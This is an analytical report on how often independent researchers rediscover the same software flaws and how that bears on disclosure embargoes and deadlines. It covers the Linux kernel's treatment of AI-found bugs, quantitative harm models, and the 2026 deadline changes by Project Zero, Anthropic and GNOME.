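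The low figure for OpenSSL may reflect poor records. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon both found Heartbleed, a flaw in that library, within a few days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta. Someone affiliated with the project also told the researchers that open-source maintainers may patch a flaw within seven days, which leaves little time for anyone else to report it.

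### Why the two studies disagree

RAND and the Harvard team studied different sets of flaws and counted rediscoveries differently. RAND started with flaws that one group held privately and counted how many became known outside the group. A flaw that is easy to find is unlikely to stay in such a collection for long. The Harvard team started with all the serious flaws that people had reported to vendors, including easy ones, and counted a rediscovery whenever any two parties had found the same flaw.

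Both samples also miss some finders. If a criminal group or a foreign state had found one of RAND's 207 flaws and kept quiet, RAND couldn't have known. The Harvard data omit everyone who doesn't report, and almost everyone who finds a flaw after the patch, when there is little credit left to claim. RAND also had accurate dates for only 61 per cent of its flaws, or roughly 127. For a finder with an ordinary flaw in a popular product, the Harvard figures are probably the better starting point, because her flaw is more like those in that sample.

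One small piece of evidence about what attackers know comes from 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from America's National Security Agency. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already turned up in use elsewhere. Herr and colleagues advised scepticism about the resulting rate of 20 per cent, since nobody outside the agency knows what part of its stock leaked.

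The Harvard data also show that the simple model's steady rate underestimates rediscovery over short periods. If Android's 21.9 per cent built up evenly over a year, about 6 per cent of flaws would have a second finder after three months, but the researchers measured 20.2 per cent. For Chrome, the model gives about 3 per cent, and they measured 9.5 per cent. More than 60 per cent of rediscovery in both products happened within a month of the first report.

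Part of this is an effect of the method, because the counting largely stops when a patch comes out. But flaws that are easy to find also attract a second finder within days or weeks, while hard ones may never do so. A finder who uses the yearly average to plan a 90-day wait will underestimate the risk of rediscovery if her flaw is easy to find and overestimate it if her flaw is hard to find.

The rate for a single flaw can also change suddenly. Heartbleed sat in OpenSSL for about two years before two parties found it within days of each other. If each had found it at a random time in those two years, the chance of both finding it within seven days of each other would have been about 2 per cent. Heartbleed is famous partly because of this coincidence, so it isn't a typical case. Still, the timing suggests something had drawn attention to that code or made the search easier. A new tool that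 thousands of people start using in the same month could have the same effect on many flaws at once.

### Eleven people report the same flaw

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, an analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He concluded that someone who finds a flaw is no longer likely to be the only one who knows about it.

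Ten other reports in 42 days is about 0.24 a day. At that rate, the chance that someone else will find the flaw within 30 days is 1 − exp(−7.1), or more than 99.9 per cent. Keeping this flaw secret therefore had very little benefit, and the vendor had evidently left it unfixed for weeks after the first report.

That rate isn't a reliable estimate for flaws in general, because Anand chose the case to illustrate an argument, and people don't write articles about flaws that nobody else reported. Extreme clusters also occurred before AI tools were common. One flaw in the Harvard data had 11 duplicates, one more than Anand's. Google's security team likewise wrote in *Duplicates*, its advice to researchers, that it had seen duplicates for all types of bugs, including complex chains, and had once received two reports seconds apart. The important question is whether clusters that used to be rare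 are now normal, and the best evidence comes from open-source maintainers.

### Maintainers begin to doubt the embargo

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley asked other maintainers on 28 April how they were handling a flood of reports from researchers who used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud-computing project OpenStack, wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw discovered this way, in which case there was no point in keeping it under embargo.

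Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that an LLM will give a similar result to anyone who asks a similar question. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, added that his team was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups before embargoes had ended. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said different groups were reporting the same kernel issue within a few days, before developers could merge a fix. Another kernel developer, Willy Tarreau, said he was increasingly treating such flaws as already public.

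Stanley also gave reasons for handling reports in public that would carry some weight even if no two researchers ever found the same flaw. OpenStack allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but Stanley wrote the next day that the volume of private reports was causing embargoes to be broken early by accident. Developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were still secret. He worried that the companies running them would train new models on the conversations and so reveal the flaws to other users. Handling the reports in public would avoid both problems and let more of the community help.

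Colleagues had given him several reasons to keep the embargo:

- Some business contracts for AI services promise that the model won't learn from a customer's conversations, or won't reveal what it learns to other customers.
- New information takes about six months to reach the public models, which is longer than OpenStack's longest embargo.
- AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone can find a flaw with one is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money.

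Stanley doubted that all companies would keep such promises or that the six-month delay would last. Of the three objections, the one about cost matters most because it applies to rediscovery itself, while the other two concern leaks through training data. But it gets weaker as the tools get cheaper. In the end Stanley kept embargoes, but said that for now he would remind colleagues to use one only when necessary and to be careful with public AI services while it lasted.

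### The Linux kernel's rule

Linux kernel developers used to tell people, in the documentation page *Security bugs*, to report a flaw privately unless they had good reason to think it was public or trivial to discover. Their example was a flaw that a widely available scanning tool would find. This rule was already close to the general norm, and the developers now had to decide whether to treat AI tools the same way.

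Tarreau had drafted new text on which bugs count as security bugs. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a simpler rule: "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". He argued that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is, almost by definition, not secret. He made an exception for special hardware and efforts on the scale of a nation state. He also thought secrecy makes bugs harder to fix because fewer people can work on them, and admitted that the state of his inbox might be influencing him.

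Tarreau replied in *Documentation* (2026), the kernel mailing-list discussion of his draft, that this was "only 99.9% true". He knew from using such tools that skill mattered a lot and luck even more, so a finder might occasionally have something that nobody else had. But the number of duplicate reports had risen sharply, with up to three for one issue within two days. He wanted an exception for finders who were confident that nobody had repeated their work, though he recognized that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

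The text that Tarreau posted on 9 May has no such exception, and the same wording is now in the kernel's source. The Linux kernel documentation says that anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public". It says the reporter may have valid reasons to disagree, but that in the security team's experience several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. A reporter who isn't sure whether something is a security bug should still report it privately.

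A reporter who treats a bug as public describes it on a public list but withholds the reproducer, which is code that triggers the bug, and offers it to maintainers in private. Tarreau reasoned that unskilled attackers do the most damage and that withholding working code slows them down. The delay may be short, since the same documentation notes that AI tools can often write a reproducer. An attacker with such a tool may need little more than the public description.

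### Objections to treating AI finds as public

Joshua Peisach objected in the kernel discussion that a flaw anyone could find is different from one people already know about. Anyone has always been able to search the kernel's code, but announcing a bug before a patch exists tells far more people than the few who had noticed it. Kroah-Hartman sided with Torvalds, citing months of duplicate reports. Tarreau replied to Peisach that the team had seen about one duplicate a day in the previous week. He had also asked a model running on his own machine to search the kernel's networking code for one class of bug, and it found a recently published one without a hint. He thought criminals were probably already using some of these bugs.

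Tarreau's experiment supports his view that these bugs are easy to find, though it is a single case. The figure of one duplicate a day is harder to interpret because he didn't say how many reports the team received. One duplicate in ten reports would be a rate of 10 per cent, no higher than Chrome's before AI tools, while one in two would be 50 per cent. The developers who read these reports every day were convinced that something had changed, and their judgement deserves weight. But they were also overwhelmed and had much to gain from a rule that moved reports off the private list.

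The kernel's rule may also be wrong to distinguish bugs by whether the finder used AI. AI tools may be able to find a bug that somebody found by hand, and Peisach pointed out that a person who used AI might not have needed it. Under the rule, two people could find the same bug on the same day and have to report it differently.

One contributor to the oss-security thread, writing as ROI AI from a company's sales address, denied that duplicates were common. ROI AI claimed to have reported about a dozen flaws to one project, none of which had been called invalid or a duplicate. ROI AI later identified the project as OpenStack and complained that it had made one of the reports public. Bachmeyer answered the claim about duplicates by quoting Lang's report of them. He also suspected that he was arguing with a marketing machine, and noted that embargoes can delay a patch.

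Even if the claim is true, a dozen flaws are too few to reveal much about moderate rates of rediscovery. If each had a 12.7 per cent chance of a duplicate, the Harvard average, all twelve would escape duplication about one time in five, compared with about once in 4,000 times if each had an even chance. So the claim, if true, is evidence against the idea that most flaws found by AI are found by someone else within weeks, at least in OpenStack. It also depends on the project reliably telling reporters about duplicates. ROI AI's suggestion that maintainers fix flaws with duplicates first is more useful.

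A more fundamental problem is that duplicates come from people who report flaws, and nobody knows how many attackers there are for each honest reporter. If, for illustration, one attacker found a flaw for every ten honest reporters, a single duplicate would imply about a 10 per cent chance that an attacker also has the flaw, and ten duplicates would raise it to 63 per cent. If attackers were ten times rarer, the figures would be 1 per cent and 10 per cent. We therefore can't answer Anand's question about how many people find a flaw and stay quiet by counting honest reports.

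The case for the kernel's rule is strongest where fixes are quick. If developers can merge a fix within a few days of a bug becoming public, the added attention does less harm than it would for a product whose vendor needs three months, although users remain exposed until they install the fix. A project with slower fixes could accept the evidence about duplicates and still prefer a short embargo, as GNOME did when it set a 30-day limit.

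### What a finder can check

The finder of the archive flaw can start by asking the vendor whether anyone else has reported it. Even one independent duplicate is strong evidence that the flaw is easy to find. The timing of the reports matters as much as their number, and a second report within a week suggests that more are coming. She should check that the reports are independent, because researchers follow each other's work and may all look in the same place after a well-known discovery.

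A lack of duplicate reports can also be evidence that the flaw a researcher has found is hard to find. Suppose that 20 flaws in every 100 are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of another report within 90 days, and that the other 80 are hard, with a 1 per cent chance. After 90 days without a duplicate, the chance that hers is an easy one has fallen from 20 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. She learns much less from the wait if hardly anybody tests the product or the vendor doesn't record duplicates.

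She can also ask the vendor and, where possible, the organisations that run the product whether they have seen signs of exploitation. In the file-server example, someone could search for uploaded archives containing file names that point outside the upload folder. Finding one from before her report would show that another person knew of the flaw or was testing for it. This is better evidence than any number of duplicate reports from honest researchers. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because many customers keep no logs and a careful attacker may delete any that exist.

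Another clue is how much effort the discovery took. Thousands of people could probably find a flaw that took an afternoon with a common tool. A flaw that took months of work, rare equipment or specialized knowledge is more likely to stay secret. Finders are poor judges of this, as Tarreau noticed, because their own work feels harder to repeat than it is. A search that is hard now may also become easy within months, before a patch is ready.

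The most direct test is whether public tools find the flaw. She can give a widely available model the server's code and ask it to look for security problems, without saying where to look or what kind of mistake to expect. If the model finds the flaw, many other people can find it the same way. Repeating the test helps, because results vary by chance. A model that finds the flaw in only one run out of 20 has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 100 separate runs. If she needs to point the model to the right function first, the result is much weaker evidence of what a stranger would find. To avoid the leak that Stanley worried about, she can run the test on her own machine, although a model small enough to run there may miss what a larger one would find.

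## How long to wait before publishing: a model with numbers

A finder who has estimated how likely others are to discover the same flaw still has to choose how many days to wait before publishing it. Economists began to model this choice in the 2000s, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each person's best choice depends on what others do.

### What the economic models found

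*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a game between a social planner and a vendor. The planner, which represents a body such as CERT/CC, wants to keep the total cost to society low. It sets the date on which the flaw becomes public, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor considers only its own costs. It saves money by working slowly and bears only part of the damage that attacks do to its customers. Some attackers may find the flaw on their own while it is secret, and the rest learn of it when it is published.

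In this model, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, because its customers suffer much of the harm from the delay. The planner therefore shortens the secret period, which increases the vendor's own losses from delay. Sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day of disclosure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on when AI companies should release their models, calls this kind of game the canonical model of disclosure. The best policy in this game is an "interior" deadline, long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to give it a reason to do so.

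Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who can protect themselves with a workaround. These users give the planner more leverage, so the best secret period is shorter. But the total cost can rise, because users without a workaround, like the dentist's practice, suffer from the earlier publication.

The model's main limitation is that the planner knows the vendor's costs and can therefore work out how the vendor will respond to any deadline, whereas a real finder has to guess those costs. The model also includes only one security flaw, so the vendor never has to choose between two urgent repairs.

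*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Huseyin Cavusoglu, Hasan Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan, 2007) compares three rules: tell only the vendor, tell everyone immediately, or tell the vendor first and the public after a grace period. It assumes that the vendor weighs the cost of a patch against its own losses and may decide not to write one. The best rule depended on the risk before and after disclosure, the costs to users, and the vendor's incentive to write a patch. This is a good argument against a fixed rule, but it is difficult to apply because a finder rarely knows any of those quantities and the vendor has little reason to reveal its own.

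Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, modeled a company that discovers a flaw in software it has already sold. The company can issue an update or stay silent. Installing an update takes effort, so only customers with enough to lose will do it, and attackers can study the update and attack everyone else. Even a patch on the first day might therefore not end the harm. The economists found that a law requiring companies to disclose flaws doesn't necessarily make society better off. In their model the announcement and the update arrive together, so we can't use it to work out how long an outside finder should wait for a patch.

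*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also models users who weigh an update's protection against the burden of installing it. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if hackers can search for a zero-day with little effort. If searching is hard, the update mostly reveals a flaw that hackers would not have found. Cheap AI tools make searching easier, so they strengthen the case for issuing updates. They don't by themselves strengthen the case for publishing before an update exists, as a simpler model shows.

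### Why rediscovery alone doesn't justify publishing early

Suppose that attackers who have found a flaw and use it quietly do *s* units of harm a day. The chance that they have found it by day *t* is 1 − exp(−*rt*), as in the earlier model of rediscovery, except that *r* now counts discoveries by attackers only. The expected harm on day *t* of the secret period is therefore

*s*(1 − exp(−*rt*)).

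Once the finder publishes the flaw, it does *H* units of harm a day until the vendor releases a patch. For simplicity, we assume that everyone installs the patch immediately and that the harm then stops.

*H* should normally be at least as large as *s*, because publication adds new attackers to any who already know. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, found that, compared with limited disclosure, full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more of the target population, and raised the risk of a first attack. The study did not compare disclosure with silence, so it supports the direction of the effect but not any particular value of *H*.

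Now suppose that the vendor will release the patch on a fixed day whatever the finder does, and that users can't protect themselves before then. Each day of early publication replaces a harm of *s*(1 − exp(−*rt*)) with a harm of *H*. The first amount is always less than *s*, and *H* is at least *s*, so waiting for the patch is better at every value of *r*. Even if attackers had the flaw from the first day, the daily harm would be *s* with secrecy and *H* with publication, so publishing early still wouldn't help.

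This supports Joshua Peisach's objection to the kernel's rule. A high rate of rediscovery makes secrecy less useful, but a finder who wants to publish early needs a further reason, either that users will protect themselves or that the vendor will work faster.

The first reason holds only if many users act. With the invented values *s* = 1 and *H* = 5, a published flaw does five times as much harm a day as one that attackers use quietly. If some users switch off the vulnerable feature as soon as they hear of the flaw, and the harm falls in proportion, publication does less harm than secrecy only when more than 80 per cent of users switch it off. That is true even if attackers certainly have the flaw already. The operators of specialist equipment might reach that share if there are only a few hundred of them and they are well staffed, but the file server's several thousand customers probably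 wouldn't.

The second reason, a faster fix, can justify publishing immediately if the gain in speed is large. Suppose the private route takes 90 days and attackers find such flaws at a rate of 0.05 a day, or once every 20 days on average. The secret period then causes about 70 units of harm. Immediate publication causes 5 units a day, so it does less harm if the fix arrives within 14 days. If the rate is only 0.00016 a day, the secret period causes about 0.6 units, and the vendor would have to produce the fix within about three hours for immediate publication to do less harm. This makes the kernel's rule easier to defend, because its fixes are often quick.

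For an ordinary vendor, publishing on day one probably doesn't speed up the patch enough to be worthwhile. In the earlier example based on *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, publication cut the average wait for a patch from 100 days to 40. In this model, a published flaw does 200 units of harm in 40 days, while a secret one does at most 100 in 100 days. Publishing on day one would do less harm only if *H* were less than 2.5 times *s*.

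### A deadline that makes the vendor hurry

A disclosure deadline can make the vendor work faster while the flaw is still secret. If the vendor believes the threat to publish and meets the deadline, users get a patch earlier. The flaw becomes public before a patch is available only if the vendor misses the deadline.

Let the deadline be *T* days after the report. The vendor releases the patch on that day with probability *q*, and otherwise releases it 30 days late. The finder publishes on day *T* either way. Adding up the daily harm over the secret period gives *s*[*T* − (1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r*]. A late fix adds 30 days at *H* a day, and this happens with probability 1 − *q*. The expected harm is therefore

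*s*[*T* − (1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r*] + (1 − *q*) × 30*H*.

A shorter deadline reduces the first term by ending the secret period sooner. It raises the second term, because more vendors will miss it.

This comparison of 90-day and 30-day deadlines keeps *s* = 1 and *H* = 5, and assumes that vendors meet the 90-day deadline 97 per cent of the time and the 30-day deadline 80 per cent of the time. These percentages are also invented, and actual ones vary a great deal. In the most recent batch of 28 fixes that *SoK* (2026) counted at the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and reports them to vendors, the median fix took 148 days against a deadline of 120.

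The lower discovery rate, 0.00016 a day, corresponds to RAND's estimate of 5.7 per cent a year. The higher rate, 0.05 a day, is about a fifth of the rate at which other people reported the online-store flaw that Himanshu Anand found. Both estimates come from counts that include honest finders, so the rate for attackers alone may be lower.

| Attackers' discovery rate | Deadline | Harm during secrecy | Harm from late fixes | Total |
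|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 a day | 90 days | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.00016 a day | 30 days | 0.1 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.05 a day | 90 days | 70.2 | 4.5 | 74.7 |
| 0.05 a day | 30 days | 14.5 | 30.0 | 44.5 |

If attackers rarely find the flaw, keeping it secret does almost no harm, and the 90-day deadline is about six times better than the 30-day one. If they find it within weeks, most of the harm under the 90-day deadline happens while the flaw is still secret, so the 30-day deadline is better even though one vendor in five misses it.

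### How much depends on the invented numbers

In the second case, the 30-day deadline saves 55.8 units during the secret period, so it does better than the 90-day deadline even with many late fixes, as long as at least about 60 per cent arrive on time. If vendors met the 30-day deadline only half the time, the total would be about 89 units, and 90 days would be the better choice. In the first case, the 30-day deadline saves almost nothing, so it does better only if at least about 97 per cent of fixes arrive on time, practically the same share as at 90 days.

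If *q* is 97 per cent for the 90-day deadline and 80 per cent for the 30-day one, the two do equally well when *r* is about 0.0095 a day. At that rate, an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days about 57 per cent of the time. That share is far above any average measured before AI tools became common. The highest three-month figure in the Harvard data was 20.2 per cent, for Android. Even if all those second finders had been attackers, the totals would be about 14 units at 90 days and 31 at 30. So the model supports the 90-day deadline for conditions before AI tools were common.

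It is harder to say whether conditions have changed enough. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says there are 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but it doesn't give the total number of reports, which has presumably risen too. The rise in *r* could therefore be much smaller than fifteenfold.

The model also assumes that no attacker knows of the flaw on the day of the report, which may be wrong for old code. If there is a 25 per cent chance that one does, the totals at the lower discovery rate rise to about 27 units for 90 days and 38 for 30 days. The longer deadline is still better, but by much less than before. Above a chance of about 42 per cent, the shorter deadline is better, even though hardly any other attackers would find the flaw. A single suspicious archive on a customer's server could therefore change which deadline is better.

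A larger *H* favours the longer deadline, since more harm is done when a fix is late. At the higher discovery rate, 90 days is again the better deadline once a published flaw does more than about 11 times as much harm a day as a quietly exploited one. That ratio is plausible for mass-market software, because a quiet attacker may use a flaw against only a handful of targets to avoid exposing it, while publication lets anyone attack every copy on the internet. The finder can reduce *H* by publishing without the exploit code.

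The deadline need not be either 30 or 90 days. One more day of secrecy adds expected harm of *s*(1 − exp(−*rT*)) but makes a late fix less likely. The best deadline is the one at which another day would add as much expected harm as it prevents. Finding it requires an assumption about how the chance of a late fix changes with the deadline. Suppose that chance shrinks by about 3.1 per cent of its value with each added day, a curve that passes through 20 per cent at 30 days and 3 per cent at 90. The best deadline is then about 147 days at the lower discovery rate and about 35 days at the higher one. Both are interior deadlines of the kind that Arora, Telang and Xu derived. The exact figures mean little, and 147 days is well outside the range the curve was fitted to, but they show how strongly the best deadline depends on *r*.

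At the higher rate, the total changes slowly near its minimum. It is about 44 units at 35 days, 53 at 60 days and 63 at seven days. A finder who is unsure of her numbers would lose fairly little by choosing 60 days instead of 35, and more by choosing seven.

### What the model leaves out

A vendor in a hurry may release a patch that doesn't work. In the case where a 30-day wait does better than a 90-day one, its overall advantage is about 30 units. Faulty patches would cancel that advantage if about a quarter of the patches that arrive on time left the flaw open for another 30 days, assuming that every patch written in 90 days works. That failure rate seems unlikely for a small repair like the check on archive file names, but more plausible for a change that affects many parts of a large system. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, where the vendor chooses the quality of its patch, a longer secret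 period does not always lead to a better patch.

Slow patch installation adds harm under both deadlines. If an average of 20 per cent of users remain exposed for 60 days after the patch, that adds 60 units to each total. At the higher discovery rate, the 30-day deadline still reduces harm, but by 22 per cent instead of 40. For a product whose customers take months to update, getting them to install patches sooner may reduce harm more than any change of deadline.

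More seriously, the model ignores the other flaws that vendors have to fix. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, consulted vendors before announcing shorter deadlines in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), vendors worried that a harsh deadline would push them to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones reported by other people. Suppose a vendor meets the 30-day deadline by postponing work on a flaw that is twice as severe and that attackers are already using quietly. The finder would see that the vendor met her deadline, but not that it delayed the other fix. That delay, if it lasted 30 days, would add 60 units of harm, twice what the shorter deadline prevents on the first flaw.

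Competing reports also make *q* depend on what other finders do. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes a model of an organisation that can repair only so many flaws at a time and gets worse at sorting reports as they pile up. In that model the backlog leaves systems exposed, so finding flaws faster isn't enough to protect them. The same reasoning applies to deadlines. One finder who asks for a fix in 30 days may get it because everybody else allows 90. If all of them ask for 30, the share of fixes that arrive on time could fall below the 60 per cent needed to make the shorter deadline worthwhile.

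Severity has no term of its own in the formula, but it can enter through *s* and *H*. If a flaw is three times as severe and both values triple, the harm triples at every deadline and the best deadline stays the same. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets its dates for a similar reason. It argues that severity changes the impact on users but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That argument holds if *r* and *q* don't depend on severity, but they probably do. Attackers have more reason to search for severe flaws, and *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that vendors fix such flaws sooner. Both effects favour a shorter deadline for severe flaws. Anthropic's new policy allows 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for all others, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

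The model also assumes that every late vendor eventually delivers a fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that some of the vendors Project Zero consulted warned that an abrupt change could lead some to stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly predicted in ITPro that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". If the 30-day deadline led just two vendors in every hundred to leave a published flaw open for a year instead of 30 days, it would add about 33 units of expected harm and make 90 days the better choice, even at the higher discovery rate. A year at 5 units a day is probably too pessimistic, because some users would abandon the product or find a workaround. But a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings can quit without penalty, and the finder can't use a deadline to put pressure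 on him after that.

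## Disclosure deadlines and whether vendors meet them

Most finders announce a standard deadline in advance and apply it to nearly every flaw they report, so that vendors know what to expect. For years the usual deadline was 90 days, but in 2026 several finders began to shorten it.

### How 90 days became the usual deadline

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. Its stated aim is to balance the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time to respond. The Zero Day Initiative allows vendors 120 days. If a vendor misses that deadline, the Initiative publishes a limited advisory with ways for defenders to reduce the risk. Google's security team asked vendors in 2010 to fix critical flaws within 60 days.

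Google's Project Zero began in 2014 with a 90-day deadline. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors set the date, according to the team's policy FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw. The team wanted an ambitious deadline that vendors could realistically meet, so it based the number partly on how fast vendors could work, not only on how fast attackers find flaws.

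The team has changed the details several times. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors who promised a fix within that time, because a vendor's monthly release might fall two days after the deadline. In 2020 it began to publish on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw on day 20. Tim Willis of Project Zero explained that vendors who finished early would give users more time to install the patch. He also hoped vendors would use the full 90 days to fix the underlying cause, since some patches were so narrow that attackers could revive an exploit with minor changes.

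Willis wrote in 2021 that the team had seen no significant shift in how long vendors took to develop patches under the 2020 rule. Project Zero then adopted a rule called "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users a further 30 days to install it. Such changes matter beyond Google because many research teams model their own policies on Project Zero's, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

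### How often vendors meet the deadline

In 2020 Willis reported that vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of flaws within Project Zero's deadline. People still cite that figure, which describes conditions in 2019. Over the team's whole history up to 29 July 2025, vendors met the deadline for 2,036 of 2,131 flaws, or 95.5 per cent.

These percentages count a fix during the grace period as on time. Between the start of the grace period in February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 in the following two weeks. Subtracting these figures from the lifetime totals leaves 204 flaws from before the grace period, of which vendors fixed 169 (83 per cent) in time. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days therefore hardly changed. Most of the improvement in the overall figure came from the extra two weeks, although some vendors might have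 finished sooner if they hadn't been able to ask for more time.

It is hard to say how much of the speed-up since 2014 the deadline caused. Project Zero mentions one vendor whose response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years and another that doubled the regularity of its updates. The team chose these examples, and there is no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Many of its reports also go to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, which employ full-time security staff. The median fix in the recent Zero Day Initiative batch arrived four weeks after the deadline.

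By 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency*, a running list of the team's reports, included 46 reports from that year that were at least 90 days old.

| Days since the report | Flaws the vendor had fixed | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 33% |
| 60 | 21 | 46% |
| 90 | 37 | 80% |
| 104 | 40 | 87% |

The other six were still open. Five were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android system, and the sixth, a Samsung flaw, had passed its deadline two days earlier. The true shares may be slightly lower than the table shows, because the list groups flaws that a vendor declined to fix with those it fixed.

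Two-thirds of these fixes would have missed a 30-day deadline. If we use these shares in the earlier model, a 90-day deadline does less harm than a 30-day one (about 100 units versus 116), even if attackers find flaws within weeks. But this assumes that a shorter deadline wouldn't make vendors work faster, which is almost certainly wrong.

Release schedules seem to account for some of the delay. Project Zero sent Samsung's mobile division three reports on 3 August. Samsung fixed one on 8 September and another exactly four weeks later, and the third was still open in November. Apple fixed eight flaws on one day in October, and Oracle fixed five on one day in September. A company that ships updates once a month can lose most of a 30-day deadline waiting for the next release. It could release more often, but it would also have to test more often.

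### Project Zero's "Full X" policy

Project Zero announced on 13 November 2026 that it would publish each flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Silvanovich (2026) called this policy "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*, where X is the number of days. X starts at 90, drops to 60 on 2 February 2027 and reaches 30 on 3 January 2028. "Full 90" is close to the 2020 rule that failed to speed vendors up, so any new pressure on them has to come mainly from the later, shorter deadlines.

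Natalie Silvanovich, a member of the team, gave several reasons. Large language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw while it is still secret. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the old 30-day period for installing patches protected users less than it appeared to. She gave no figure for how often other people find the same flaws as the team.

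Her other reason was the team's workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed, particularly when the code ran on the vendor's own servers. Some vendors temporarily switch off the vulnerable code instead of patching it, which makes it harder to decide whether the flaw is fixed. Under Full X, the team will still record whether a flaw is fixed, but this no longer affects the disclosure date, so software can handle the schedule.

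Project Zero's deadline has three standing exceptions. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may publish early if somebody else has made the details public, and will do so if the vendor asks. It also still grants rare extensions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that it kept secret for 216 days. By mid-2025 it had extended the deadline for only ten of 2,103 reports.

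The 14-day grace period is gone, which could lead to many more flaws becoming public without a patch. Under the old rules, this happened to 60 of the 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025. Without the grace period, the number would have been 298 if every vendor had worked at the same speed.

Vendors' main objection was that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their procedures. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, so the team is reducing the deadline in stages. This also partly addresses the warning that some vendors would stop trying. It does less to address the concern that vendors will fix Project Zero's flaws before more severe ones. The team had already acknowledged that some vendors did this, and it expected the problem to shrink as more researchers set deadlines.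 The problem may shrink if vendors hire more people.

Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers. Turning one of its reports into a working attack took considerable skill, and anyone with that skill could usually find other flaws to exploit. This argument is weaker now because AI tools reduce the work of building an attack, and a shorter deadline will probably leave more flaws unfixed when they are published. The case for Full X therefore depends heavily on whether the threat of publication makes vendors fix flaws faster.

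### Anthropic, GNOME and OpenAI

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, the AI company Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), vendors will have 30 days to fix critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days to fix all others, starting with reports sent from 1 January 2027. The previous policy allowed 90 days, which the company said made sense when a flaw could stay private for months. It says it now sees a higher rate of rediscovery, but it published no figure with the announcement.

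Anthropic's deadlines are more flexible than Project Zero's. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a vendor who is making progress ask for 14 more days. For a flaw that attackers are using, the target is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator. The company will also negotiate a longer schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure or internet standards, which take more than a month to fix.

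Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* pointed out that Anthropic didn't say which deadline does.

Anthropic also admitted that it was still holding back serious flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind, but vendors who see deadlines go unenforced have less reason to believe the next one. A shorter deadline will put little pressure on vendors unless Anthropic enforces it more strictly than the old one.

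GNOME, a project that makes a desktop for Linux, had already shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. According to its announcement, the person who tracked its security reports had noticed that maintainers either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or didn't fix it at all. Once a neglected flaw became public, other contributors sometimes tried to fix it. Keeping it secret from day 31 to day 90 therefore gave attackers more time and produced almost no extra fixes. This is a good argument for a project with that pattern, but a poor one for Samsung, which took 60 days or more to fix most of its 2026 flaws.

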